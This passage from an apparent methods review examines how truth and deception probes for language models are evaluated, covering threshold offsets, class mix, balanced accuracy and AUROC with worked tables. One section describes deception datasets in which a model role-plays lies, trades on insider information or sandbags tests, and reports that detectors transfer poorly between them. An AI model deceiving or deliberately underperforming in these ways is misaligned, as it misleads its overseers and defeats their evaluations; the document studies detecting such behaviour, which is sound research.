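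Number comparisons complicate the account of polarity. Bürger and colleagues found that statements in larger_than and smaller_than separate along t_G but not along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, as if the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated. TTPD still reached 98% and 99% on the two datasets. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points, so its performance depended heavily on the training sample. We cannot tell whether the direction or the threshold was unstable without the AUROC of the individual runs.

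Averages over datasets can hide a few large offsets. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read* (2026) tests probes for a model's compliance, rather than for truth, across all 380 ordered pairs of 20 domains. Moving to a new domain lowered AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.943 and average accuracy from 0.903 to 0.880, but accuracy fell to about 0.56 in the worst cases. A threshold with a 5% false positive rate in its own domain had a 7% rate in the median pair and a rate above 25% in the tail.

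### Medical statements in four styles

Datasets usually differ in topic, wording and difficulty at once, so it is hard to tell which difference moved the scores. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to change one of these at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and internet slang. For example, a question about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note style.

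They trained linear probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles. Each test set has 200 statements, exactly half of them true. The same yes/no prompt accompanied every statement. The table gives averages over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Style | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at Youden threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
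| Textbook | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Internet slang | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Clinical note | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The Youden threshold maximises the sum of the true-positive and true-negative rates. That sum minus 1 is the Youden index, which is 0 for a probe that gives every statement the same answer and 1 for a perfect probe. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the Youden threshold also maximises accuracy. Mishra and colleagues chose it using the same 200 statements on which they measured accuracy, so the last column is an optimistic upper limit, as they point out.

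The change of style lowered AUROC by 0.10 on average. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell by 9 percentage points, from 0.70 to an average of 0.61 over the three new styles. At the Youden threshold it still fell by nearly 8 points, from 0.73 to 0.66. Using the best threshold for each style would therefore have removed only about a fifth of the loss, because the rest came from worse ranking.

The scores may still have moved. Mishra and colleagues also report F1, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of "true" answers that are correct. F1 and accuracy together determine how many of the 200 statements each probe called true at a threshold of 0.5. The table gives this number, with the Youden threshold in brackets.

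| Model | Textbook | Patient | Internet slang | Clinical note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 (0.98) | 144 (1.00) | 29 (0.00) | 57 (0.49) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93 (0.79) | 116 (0.67) | 43 (0.00) | 15 (0.00) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 (0.90) | 93 (0.99) | 63 (0.09) | 158 (0.99) |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 (0.64) | 73 (0.97) | 64 (0.04) | 149 (1.00) |

On textbook statements, every probe labeled between 89 and 100 statements true, close to the correct number of 100. On slang, all four probes labeled far fewer true. On clinical notes, the two Gemma probes labeled most statements false, while the Qwen and Llama probes labeled most true. A correction worked out on one model could therefore make another model's probe less accurate.

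The most extreme case is Gemma-3-4B on clinical notes. Its probe classified only 15 statements as true, 11 of them correctly, which corresponds to a downward offset of about 1.5 standard deviations. Accuracy was 0.535, hardly better than guessing. The Youden threshold raised it to 0.615, which closed less than half of the gap to the 0.715 that the same model reached on textbook statements, also with the Youden threshold.

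The Youden thresholds vary more than the counts. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold is 0.64 on textbook prose, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on slang. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style preserves the ranking but not the scale of the scores. These differences probably exaggerate the shift. Many of the probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so a large change in the threshold may alter the answers to only a few statements. Mishra and colleagues also picked the best layer separately for each model and style, so the thresholds for one model may belong to probes at different layers.

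Chance also affects where the best threshold falls. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, point out that trying every possible threshold and keeping the best one gives more variable results than methods that smooth the data or correctly assume normal distributions. They cite a review of a depression questionnaire in which 27 studies found 17 different best thresholds, from 7 to 27 points. The threshold for Llama-3-8B on patient questions looks like an example of this variability. At 0.5, the probe called only 73 of the 200 statements true, which suggests that the threshold should be lower, but the Youden threshold was 0.97. It gave six more correct answers than 0.5.

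Mishra and colleagues also measured calibration, or whether statements given a probability of 0.8, for example, are true 80% of the time. Expected calibration error sorts the statements into ten bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of true statements, weighting each bin by its size. A value below 0.05 usually counts as good. The error averaged 0.341 over all models and styles, but it was already 0.231 on textbook statements, where the probes called about half of the statements true. Calibration error also rises when probabilities are too extreme in both directions, so it cannot be used to measure the offset.

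Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores using labelled statements, reduced the average error to 0.135. Mishra and colleagues fitted it separately for each model and style, so it could correct both the offset and the overconfidence. But for one question about p-values, the Llama probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct one 0.003. No threshold or rescaling of this kind would classify both answers correctly.

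The estimated effect of style also depends on the choice of layer. Mishra and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on each style's test set, which requires labels from that style. When they chose the layer using only textbook statements, the average loss of AUROC rose from 0.10 to 0.16.

### From one exam collection to another

The ranking worsened more when Mishra and colleagues applied the same probes to other exam questions. AUROC fell by 0.12 on MMLU-medical, a set of medical questions from a general knowledge benchmark, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, compared with only 0.03 for a change of medical specialty within MedQA. They give no thresholds for the two other collections, but the AUROCs limit the accuracy a new threshold could achieve. In the normal model, the maximum is about 0.61 on MMLU-medical, where the average AUROC was 0.65, and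 about 0.54 on MedMCQA, where it was 0.56.

It is less clear why the ranking got so much worse on MedMCQA. The question format does not seem to be responsible. AUROC stayed at 0.56 after Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as longer, MedQA-style case descriptions without changing the answers. Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the cause is how MedMCQA's items are made, most plausibly how the wrong answers were written.

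Claude's rewriting may also be part of the explanation. In the rewritten MedQA statements, correct answers tend to be longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on them, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. A probe trained on MedQA could learn to use length, which would help little on MedMCQA. When Claude rewrote both the questions and the answers of 100 MedMCQA items, the MedQA probe reached 0.73 on them.

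Mishra and colleagues also trained and tested a probe on the original MedQA answers, where word count gives almost no help. It reached 0.65, so answer length isn't the whole signal. They argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons because they built the inputs for every condition in the same way. That is a fair defence of the comparison between styles, since Claude rewrote all four, but it is less convincing for MedMCQA, because the 0.78 comes from rewritten answers and the 0.56 from original ones. Measured against 0.65, the loss would be 0.09 instead of 0.21, although that comparison involves two different probes.

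### Where a new threshold would have been enough

An offset explains nearly all of TTPD's errors on the city sentences and the role-played lies. It also explains the results of Azaria and Mitchell's probes on the later layers of OPT-6.7b, where the new threshold made accuracy on generated sentences at least as high as on unseen topics. Worse ranking explains most of the loss for logistic regression on the lies and for the medical probes in new styles. On MedMCQA, the ranking is too poor for any threshold to give a good result. At the 20th layer of OPT-6.7b, the offset and the worse ranking contributed about equally.

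The size of the offset is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a new threshold can recover. The estimated offsets are similar for TTPD on the city sentences (at least 1.2 standard deviations) and Gemma-3-4B on clinical notes (about 1.5). Resetting the threshold would raise TTPD's accuracy from 0.87 to almost 1, because the true and false city sentences barely overlap along t_G. Resetting it for the Gemma probe gives 0.615, because the true and false notes overlap almost completely.

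## How does the mix of true and false statements change accuracy?

Most of the accuracies in the last two sections came from datasets, real or hypothetical, in which about half the statements are true. If two datasets have different shares of true statements, a probe's accuracy can differ greatly between them, even if it accepts the same proportion of true statements and rejects the same proportion of false ones in both.

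### Accuracy as a weighted mean

Write π for the class mix, the share of true statements in a dataset, and TPR and TNR for the true-positive and true-negative rates. Then

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

Rearranging this separates balanced accuracy from the effect of the mix:

accuracy = balanced accuracy + (π − ½)(TPR − TNR)

The second term is zero if half the statements are true, or if the two rates are equal. A probe with a well-placed threshold usually has similar rates, so its accuracy hardly depends on the mix. An offset makes the rates differ, and the mix then determines whether the extra errors fall on the larger or smaller class.

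The table uses the normal model from before, with true scores centred on +1.5, false scores on −1.5 and a threshold of 0.

| Offset | TPR | TNR | Accuracy, 80% true | Accuracy, 50% true | Accuracy, 20% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.067 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
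| Majority baseline | | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The probe with an offset of 1.5 has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 on the dataset that is 80% true, which is 10 percentage points above the majority baseline. On the dataset that is 20% true, its accuracy is 0.60, which is 20 points below the baseline. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75 on both.

Adding "not" to every statement turns a dataset that is 80% true into one that is 20% true. If the offset stayed at 1.5, accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.60, and a researcher might conclude that the probe can't handle negation.

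Measuring accuracy relative to a baseline can't show whether the probe got worse between the two datasets either. Garg proposes comparing a probe's result with a floor, which is what can be predicted from simple inputs such as a statement's wording, and a ceiling, which is what could be predicted from the full input. He then reports how much of the gap between them the probe covers. With the majority baseline as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the probe covers (0.90 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.5 of the gap on the first dataset and −1 on the second. Comparing the probe with this baseline does show whether using it at this threshold gives more correct answers than ignoring it.

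In the normal model, an offset cannot push accuracy below 0.5 when the classes are equal in size, but when 20% of the statements are true, an offset of 3 lowers accuracy to 0.25 while AUROC stays at 0.98. Accuracy far below 0.5 is therefore a sign of a reversed direction only if the classes are about equal in size. The classes are about equal in larger_than and smaller_than, so the accuracy of 0.07 between those two datasets still indicates a reversal.

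### How the source dataset's mix moves the threshold

The mix can also affect a probe during training. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a statement with activation x is true are

ln[P(true | x)/P(false | x)] = ln[p(x | true)/p(x | false)] + ln[π/(1 − π)]

The first term on the right compares how common such activations are among true statements and among false ones, and it doesn't depend on the mix. If the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, this term equals w · x + b₀ for some fixed w and b₀. Logistic regression estimates the whole left side, so with enough data its bias is b₀ + ln[π/(1 − π)], and its weight vector is w for every mix.

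King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, apply this result to the study of wars. Their data cover 303,814 pairs of countries in different years, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the bias for the artificial mix. For a truth probe with source mix π_S and target mix π_T, their correction is

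b_corrected = b − ln[π_S/(1 − π_S)] + ln[π_T/(1 − π_T)]

If 80% of the source statements are true, the log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39. The correction lowers every score by 1.39 for an evenly mixed target and by 2.77 for a target in which 20% of the statements are true.

King and Zeng also give the best threshold for two normal classes with a standard deviation of 1. It is the midpoint of the class averages, minus ln[π/(1 − π)] divided by the distance between them. In the normal model that distance is 3, so the best threshold for a dataset that is 80% true is −1.39/3 = −0.46.

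| Threshold | Accuracy, 80% true | Accuracy, 50% true | Accuracy, 20% true | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.46 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

On the dataset that is 80% true, accuracy is highest with a threshold of −0.46, but balanced accuracy is highest with a threshold of 0. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.46 accepts more true statements and more false ones, which raises accuracy because false statements are rare. If a probe trained on this dataset kept the −0.46 threshold on a target dataset that is 20% true, its accuracy would be 0.88, where 0.95 was possible, even with no shift in the activations.

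The effect is much larger when the classes overlap more. If their averages are +0.5 and −0.5, AUROC is 0.76, and training on 80% true statements puts the threshold at −1.39. The probe then accepts 97% of true statements and 81% of false ones. Its accuracy is 0.81 on data with the same mix, barely above the baseline of 0.80, but 0.58 on an evenly mixed target and 0.34 on one that is 20% true. A threshold of 0 would have given 0.69 on all three. When activations contain little information about truth, the fitted probe's output depends mostly on how common true statements were in its training data. Low accuracy in transfer from a difficult, uneven dataset may therefore have little to do with the probe's direction.

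McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, measured this effect in TabPFN-2.5, a different kind of classifier. This network classifies rows of a table after reading labelled examples, with no change to its weights. They gave it examples in which the rarer class made up 5% to 30%, and tested it on equal numbers of both classes. They corrected for the imbalance by replacing the probability threshold of 0.5 with the rarer class's share of the examples. For a logistic score, this is the same as subtracting the source log-odds from it.

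| Method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.710 | 0.446 |
| New threshold | 0.793 | 0.729 |
| Discarding examples of the common class | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Repeating examples of the rare class | 0.621 | 0.259 |

These are averages over 11 datasets. The new threshold slightly lowered accuracy on the common class and raised it much more on the rare one. On numerai28.6, balanced accuracy only rose from 0.500 to 0.504, because the classifier could barely separate the classes. AUROC also fell as the class balance became more uneven, at least on the dataset for which McDowell and colleagues plot the curve. An uneven source dataset can therefore also damage the ranking, which a new threshold cannot repair.

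The log-odds formula is less reliable for truth probes than for King and Zeng's war data. The cities dataset has 1,496 statements, and the models' activations have at least 4,096 numbers each. With so few statements in so many dimensions, some w and b will nearly always separate the training data perfectly. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses this situation for two normally distributed classes. The usual training method places the boundary too close to the rarer class, which lowers accuracy on new examples mainly in that class. As that class becomes rarer, its error rate approaches 1 and the average of the two classes' error rates approaches ½.

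In their model, the average error is lowest when the boundary lies halfway between the two class averages. Moving it there changes only the bias, but the size of the shift depends on the number of dimensions, the distance between the classes and the mix. Lyu and colleagues note that classical remedies, such as correcting the bias or giving more weight to the rarer class, are typically ineffective when the data are perfectly separable. They also prove that the errors grow with the imbalance even when the boundary is in the best position, so the direction gets worse too.

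Researchers still use class weights when they train probes. *PRISM* (2026), which studies language models that call external tools, weights each class based on its frequency in the training data. If 80% of the statements are true, giving both classes equal total weight makes each false statement count four times as much as each true one. If the log-odds formula held exactly, this weighting would remove the effect of the training data's true/false mix on the probe's bias term.

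A difference-of-means probe mostly avoids this problem because it averages each class separately. Neither its direction nor the midpoint between the averages depends systematically on the mix, although a small class's average is less precise. If a researcher adds a bias by logistic regression, as Bürger and colleagues did for their comparison, the threshold depends on the mix when the training data are uneven. Centring the data and fixing the bias at zero has the same problem, because the mean of an uneven dataset lies closer to the larger class.

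### How datasets get their mix

Marks and Tegmark built nearly all their datasets with equal numbers of true and false statements. For each city, one statement names the right country and another names a wrong one, so exactly half are true. The comparison datasets use every ordered pair of 45 different numbers, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements each. Exactly half of these are true because each pair appears in both orders. For the translation statements, they gave half the Spanish words their correct meaning and the other half a random wrong one.

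If two statements are independent and each is true half the time, their conjunction ("both A and B") is true only a quarter of the time, so a probe that always answered "false" would have an accuracy of 0.75. Marks and Tegmark therefore made each part of a conjunction true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so that the conjunction is true with probability 1/√2 × 1/√2 = ½. For disjunctions ("either A or B"), they made each part true with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29), so that the parts are both false half the time and the disjunction is true the other half.

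An even mix of true and false statements doesn't rule out shortcuts. A probe that classified each conjunction only by whether its first part is true would be right on every true conjunction (50% of the dataset) and on every false one whose first part is false (another 29%). Its accuracy and balanced accuracy would both be 0.79. A result near 0.8 on the conjunctions is therefore no evidence that a probe detects the truth of the whole statement.

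Marks and Tegmark balanced true and false statements from other researchers' datasets in two ways. CommonClaim contains sentences that a version of GPT-3 wrote and people labelled true, false or neither. Marks and Tegmark kept the sentences that labellers agreed were true or agreed were false, then removed surplus true ones until the classes were equal, leaving 4,450. For CounterFact, a collection of factual claims, they included a true and a false version of each claim, for a total of 31,960 statements.

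So the mix can't explain the differences between cells in their grid. Accuracy equals balanced accuracy on an evenly mixed target, and an evenly mixed source adds nothing to a probe's bias. Comparisons with less carefully balanced datasets are harder.

Datasets made from exam questions can be unbalanced, because a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), for example, studies truthfulness with both true/false statements and question sets such as MMLU, whose questions have four options. Turning every option into a statement would make only 25% of the statements true. The majority baseline would then be 0.75, and the probe with rates of 0.999 and 0.50 would have an accuracy of 0.62. If its offset were −1.5 instead, its accuracy would be 0.87. Mishra and colleagues avoided this imbalance in their medical datasets by pairing each correct answer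 with one wrong answer.

Researchers have less control over the mix when the labels depend on what a model did. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released three sets of dialogues in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was either honest or deceptive. In the sandbagging set, deception means deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Dataset | Honest | Deceptive | Accuracy of always answering "deceptive" |
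|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 84 | 203 | 0.71 |
| Insider trading | 80 | 91 | 0.53 |
| Sandbagging | 512 | 420 | 0.45 |

A detector with an accuracy of 0.71 on the role-play dialogues may have learned nothing, because always giving the more common label could produce the same score. The more common label also changes between datasets. *PRISM* defines its majority baseline as always giving the most frequent label in the training data. For a detector trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, that baseline is 0.45, whereas always giving the most common label in the sandbagging set would score 0.55. A paper that reports a majority baseline in transfer needs to specify whether the label comes from the training set or the test set.

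The mix of true and false statements cannot explain all of the failures when probes are tested on a different dataset. Logistic regression probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters reached average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out dialogues from their own dataset, but averaged 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, so they mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The class mix doesn't change the expected value of AUROC, so these failures come from the direction the probes learned.

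The tests are a limited guide to deception in general. The small models processed dialogues that the 70B model had produced. The role-play set consists of free conversation and the sandbagging set of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have picked up features of the format.

### What balanced accuracy repairs

Balanced accuracy replaces the weights π and 1 − π with ½ and ½. It is the accuracy the probe would have on a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements and the same two rates. Its baseline is 0.5 on every dataset, so results for different mixes are on the same scale.

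Balanced accuracy still depends on where the threshold is. With an offset of 1.5, it is 0.75 for every mix, although the same direction could reach 0.93 with a well-placed threshold. Balanced accuracy is also lower if the training mix moved the threshold away from the right place. A balanced accuracy of 0.58 could come from the overlapping classes above, with an AUROC of 0.76 and a threshold that suits 80% true statements, or from a direction with an AUROC of only 0.61 and a well-placed threshold.

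Balanced accuracy also stays constant only if the true-positive and true-negative rates do. Removing statements at random from one class leaves its rate the same on average, but adding statements that are harder or easier than the existing ones changes it. If a researcher increases the number of wrong answers per question from one to three, and the two new ones are less plausible than the first, the true-negative rate will probably rise, and balanced accuracy with it, even though the probe is the same.

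Small classes make balanced accuracy noisy. One fifth of the role-play set contains about 17 honest dialogues and 41 deceptive ones, so a single error on an honest dialogue lowers balanced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and one on a deceptive dialogue lowers it by 1.2. AUROC is also noisy with a test set of this size, and varied from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random split.

Balanced accuracy is undefined when a sample contains only one class, because one of the two rates it averages cannot be calculated. *PRISM* estimates its uncertainty by drawing 10,000 random resamples of the test data. In one analysis, 3,491 of them contained only one class, about the share expected if the rarer class appears in only one unit of the data. *PRISM* leaves these resamples out of its intervals and reports how many there were. Readers need this number because the intervals describe only the resamples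 that included both classes.

Whether to weight true and false statements equally depends on the purpose. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that using ordinary accuracy assumes the mix in the test data is the one that matters. That may be reasonable for a diagnostic test in a known population. But the mix in a truth dataset usually reflects how someone built it, and there is no natural mix for a question about the truth direction. Equal weights at least stop the builder's choice of mix from affecting the answer.

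### Precision, F1 and the Matthews correlation

Some papers report measures that look only at part of the results. Precision is the share of the statements called true that really are true:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π)(1 − TNR)]

Precision depends on the mix of true and false statements, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) observes, but the true-positive and true-negative rates do not, because each is calculated within one class. F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true statements called true, FP the number of false statements called true and FN the number of true statements called false. The next table gives these measures for the probe with rates of 0.999 and 0.50.

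| Measure | 80% true | 50% true | 20% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| F1 of always answering "true" | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

F1 varies even more than accuracy. On the dataset that is 80% true, a probe can get an F1 of 0.89 by labelling every statement true. F1 also ignores false statements that the probe correctly rejects, so it would fall from 0.94 to 0.66 on this dataset if "false" became the class of interest. The best threshold for F1 is also different. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that the best threshold generally depends on the measure, the class mix and the distributions of both classes. Mishra and colleagues' F1 values are comparable across styles because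 exactly half the statements in each of their style tests were true.

The Matthews correlation, the measure used in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also depends on the mix of true and false statements. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives a medical example with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a true-negative rate of 0.90. The correlation falls from 0.70 on the development data to 0.56 on the data in use. A drop in the share of positive cases from 50% to 10% produces this fall. Balanced accuracy would be 0.85 on both datasets. Matthews correlations from datasets with different mixes are therefore not directly comparable.

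Precision is still the right measure for some practical questions. Suppose 1% of the statements a lie detector checks are lies, and it catches 93% of the lies and clears 93% of the honest statements. Its balanced accuracy is 0.93, but only about one in eight of the statements it flags is a lie.

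## What does AUROC measure, and what does it hide?

AUROC combines the results at every possible threshold, so unlike accuracy, balanced accuracy, precision and F1, it doesn't change when the threshold moves. This makes it a natural choice for testing whether a direction transfers, but a probe with an AUROC near 1 can still be useless as a classifier if its threshold is badly placed.

### Drawing the curve

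The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, which is the share of false statements that the probe calls true. To draw it for the eight Spanish statements from the first section, we start with a threshold above the highest score and lower it past one statement at a time. Each true statement moves the curve up by 1/5, and each false one moves it right by 1/3.

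| Statement just passed | Score | Label | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 0 | 0 |
| 'perro' means 'dog' | 3.1 | true | 0 | 0.2 |
| 'carne' means 'meat' | 2.4 | true | 0 | 0.4 |
| 'agua' means 'water' | 1.8 | true | 0 | 0.6 |
| 'imaginar' means 'to imagine' | 1.2 | true | 0 | 0.8 |
| 'silla' means 'neighbor' | 0.9 | false | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 'libro' means 'book' | 0.6 | true | 0.33 | 1 |
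| 'fruta' means 'goat' | 0.3 | false | 0.67 | 1 |
| 'nariz' means 'giraffe' | −0.7 | false | 1 | 1 |

The area under this staircase is made up of three columns, one for each false statement. Each column is 1/3 wide, and its height is the share of true statements that score above that false statement: 0.8 for "neighbor" and 1 for the other two. The area is (0.8 + 1 + 1)/3 = 14/15, the same as we get by counting pairs. The two methods always agree, because the average height of the columns is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. If a true and a false statement tie, the curve moves diagonally and cuts a rectangle in half, so the tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

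Hanley and McNeil (1982) give the standard account of this result in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. Their example is 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, which one reader rated on a five-point scale. The area under the reader's curve was 0.893. They got the same number from the Wilcoxon statistic, which compares every abnormal scan with every normal one. The equality holds whatever shape the two score distributions have.

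They also connect the area to an older experiment in which a person sees one normal and one abnormal image and has to say which is which. AUROC is the share of these pairs the person would get right. For a truth probe, it is the accuracy at picking the true statement from pairs of one true and one false statement. This is easier than judging a single statement, because the probe only has to compare two scores.

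### What leaves the area unchanged

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score, doubling them all or passing them all through the logistic function doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 14/15. But in practice, rounding can create ties that the raw scores did not have. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, the logistic function turns both 40 and 50 into exactly 1.

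Changing the class balance also leaves AUROC unchanged if the new statements resemble the old ones. Suppose the dataset contains each of the three false Spanish statements ten times. The staircase then has 30 columns, each 1/30 wide, with the same heights as before, and the area is still 14/15. Accuracy at a threshold of 0 falls from 0.75 to 0.43, because the two false statements that the probe wrongly accepts now appear ten times each.

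Wrong answers added to a dataset are rarely copies of the existing ones, and adding easier ones raises AUROC, just as it raises balanced accuracy. If correct answers score 0.5 on average and wrong answers −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, AUROC is 0.76. If a researcher then adds two less plausible wrong answers for every existing one, and the added answers score −2.5 on average, AUROC rises to 0.91.

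Rare classes also make AUROC less precise. Hanley and McNeil give an approximate standard error for an area A measured on n_T true and n_F false statements:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_T − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_F − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_T × n_F)

Q₁ is the probability that two random true statements both score above a random false one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random true statement scores above two random false ones. They can be approximated as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A), where A is the AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.85 on 200 statements, the standard error is 0.028 if 100 are true, 0.055 if 20 are true and 0.077 if 10 are true. With 10 true statements, a measured 0.85 is compatible with an underlying AUROC of anything from about 0.70 upwards.

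The formula also explains why AUROC varied on the role-play dialogues from the previous section. With 41 deceptive and 17 honest dialogues in the test set, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.035, roughly in line with the range of 0.88 to 0.97 across random splits.

Detecting a small difference in AUROC between two probes takes a large test set. Hanley and McNeil calculate that researchers need 176 cases of each class for each curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Researchers who test both probes on the same statements need fewer, because they can compare the results statement by statement.

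### A good ranking with bad decisions

Adding 10 to each of the eight Spanish scores puts them all above the threshold of 0. The probe then classifies every statement as true, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, while its AUROC is still 14/15. Azaria and Mitchell found a milder case of this gap on generated sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.62 in the last layer.

Hanley and McNeil leave out the threshold to measure how well an imaging method distinguishes disease from health, separately from the decision about when to treat. That decision also depends on how common the disease is and how serious each kind of error is.

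Even as a measure of ranking, AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would choose. It averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and in half of that range the probe accepts more than half of all false statements. If a user can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1%, only the far left of the ROC curve matters.

The next table shows three probes with normally distributed scores. For each probe, the class averages are 2 apart and the two variances add up to 2, so AUROC is 0.92. The probes differ only in how the total variance is split between the two classes.

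| SD of true scores | SD of false scores | AUROC | True statements accepted at a 1% false-positive rate | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first probe accepts 74% of true statements and the last accepts 2%. When false scores spread widely, a few of them lie above nearly all the true ones, so a strict user has to set a threshold that rejects nearly all true statements too. At a false-positive rate of 50%, the order of the three probes is reversed. Hanley and McNeil also mention that two curves can cross and still have the same area. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a review for radiologists, discusses the true-positive rate at a particular false-positive rate, alongside the full area, for users with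 a strict limit on one kind of error.

### Averaging separate results or merging the data

A researcher with several target datasets can calculate an AUROC for each and average them, or pool all the statements and calculate one. The two results can differ a lot.

Take two datasets of equal size, each with equal numbers of true and false statements. In both, the class averages are 3 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so each AUROC is 0.98. But every score in dataset B is 3 higher than it would be in dataset A:

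| | True scores: mean | False scores: mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Dataset B | 4.5 | 1.5 |

After the merger, a random true statement and a random false one can come from four equally likely combinations of datasets.

| True statement from | False statement from | Difference between the means | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 0.98 |
| B | B | 3 | 0.98 |
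| B | A | 6 | 1.00 |
| A | B | 0 | 0.50 |

The merged AUROC is 0.87, the average of the last column, whereas the mean of the separate AUROCs is 0.98. True statements from A and false statements from B have the same average score, so the probe separates them no better than chance.

An offset therefore leaves AUROC unchanged when it applies to every statement in the test, but can change it when it applies to only some of them. The mean of the separate AUROCs measures how well the direction ranks statements within each dataset, while the merged AUROC also depends on whether a score means the same thing in both. The merged figure is more relevant to someone who has to use one threshold for everything, although 0.87 still overstates how well a single threshold works here, since the best one gives an accuracy of about 0.75.

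As more datasets are merged, most of the pairs that AUROC compares soon come from different datasets. With ten balanced datasets of equal size, only 10% of the pairs come from the same dataset. Merging also gives large datasets more weight than small ones, while a mean of separate AUROCs counts them all equally.

Merging can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose a direction contains no information about truth, so that AUROC is 0.5 in each dataset, and scores average 0 in A and 3 in B. If 20% of the statements in A and 80% of those in B are true, most true statements come from B and most false ones from A. The merged AUROC is then 0.79, because the probe distinguishes the datasets and the dataset predicts the label. So a merged AUROC does depend on the class mix within each dataset.

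### Below one half

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements above true ones. Reversing the probe's direction changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A, so 0.5 is the least informative value. Small departures from 0.5 may be noise, since the standard error there is about 0.04 with 100 true and 100 false statements.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to treat such values in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. The probes reduce the activations to five directions chosen for their covariance with the labels. Cho and colleagues tested the probes on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), factual claims (FEVER) and HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers. The means in the table are calculated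 from their AUROCs for each dataset.

| Model | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER | HaluEval | Mean without HaluEval | Mean with HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
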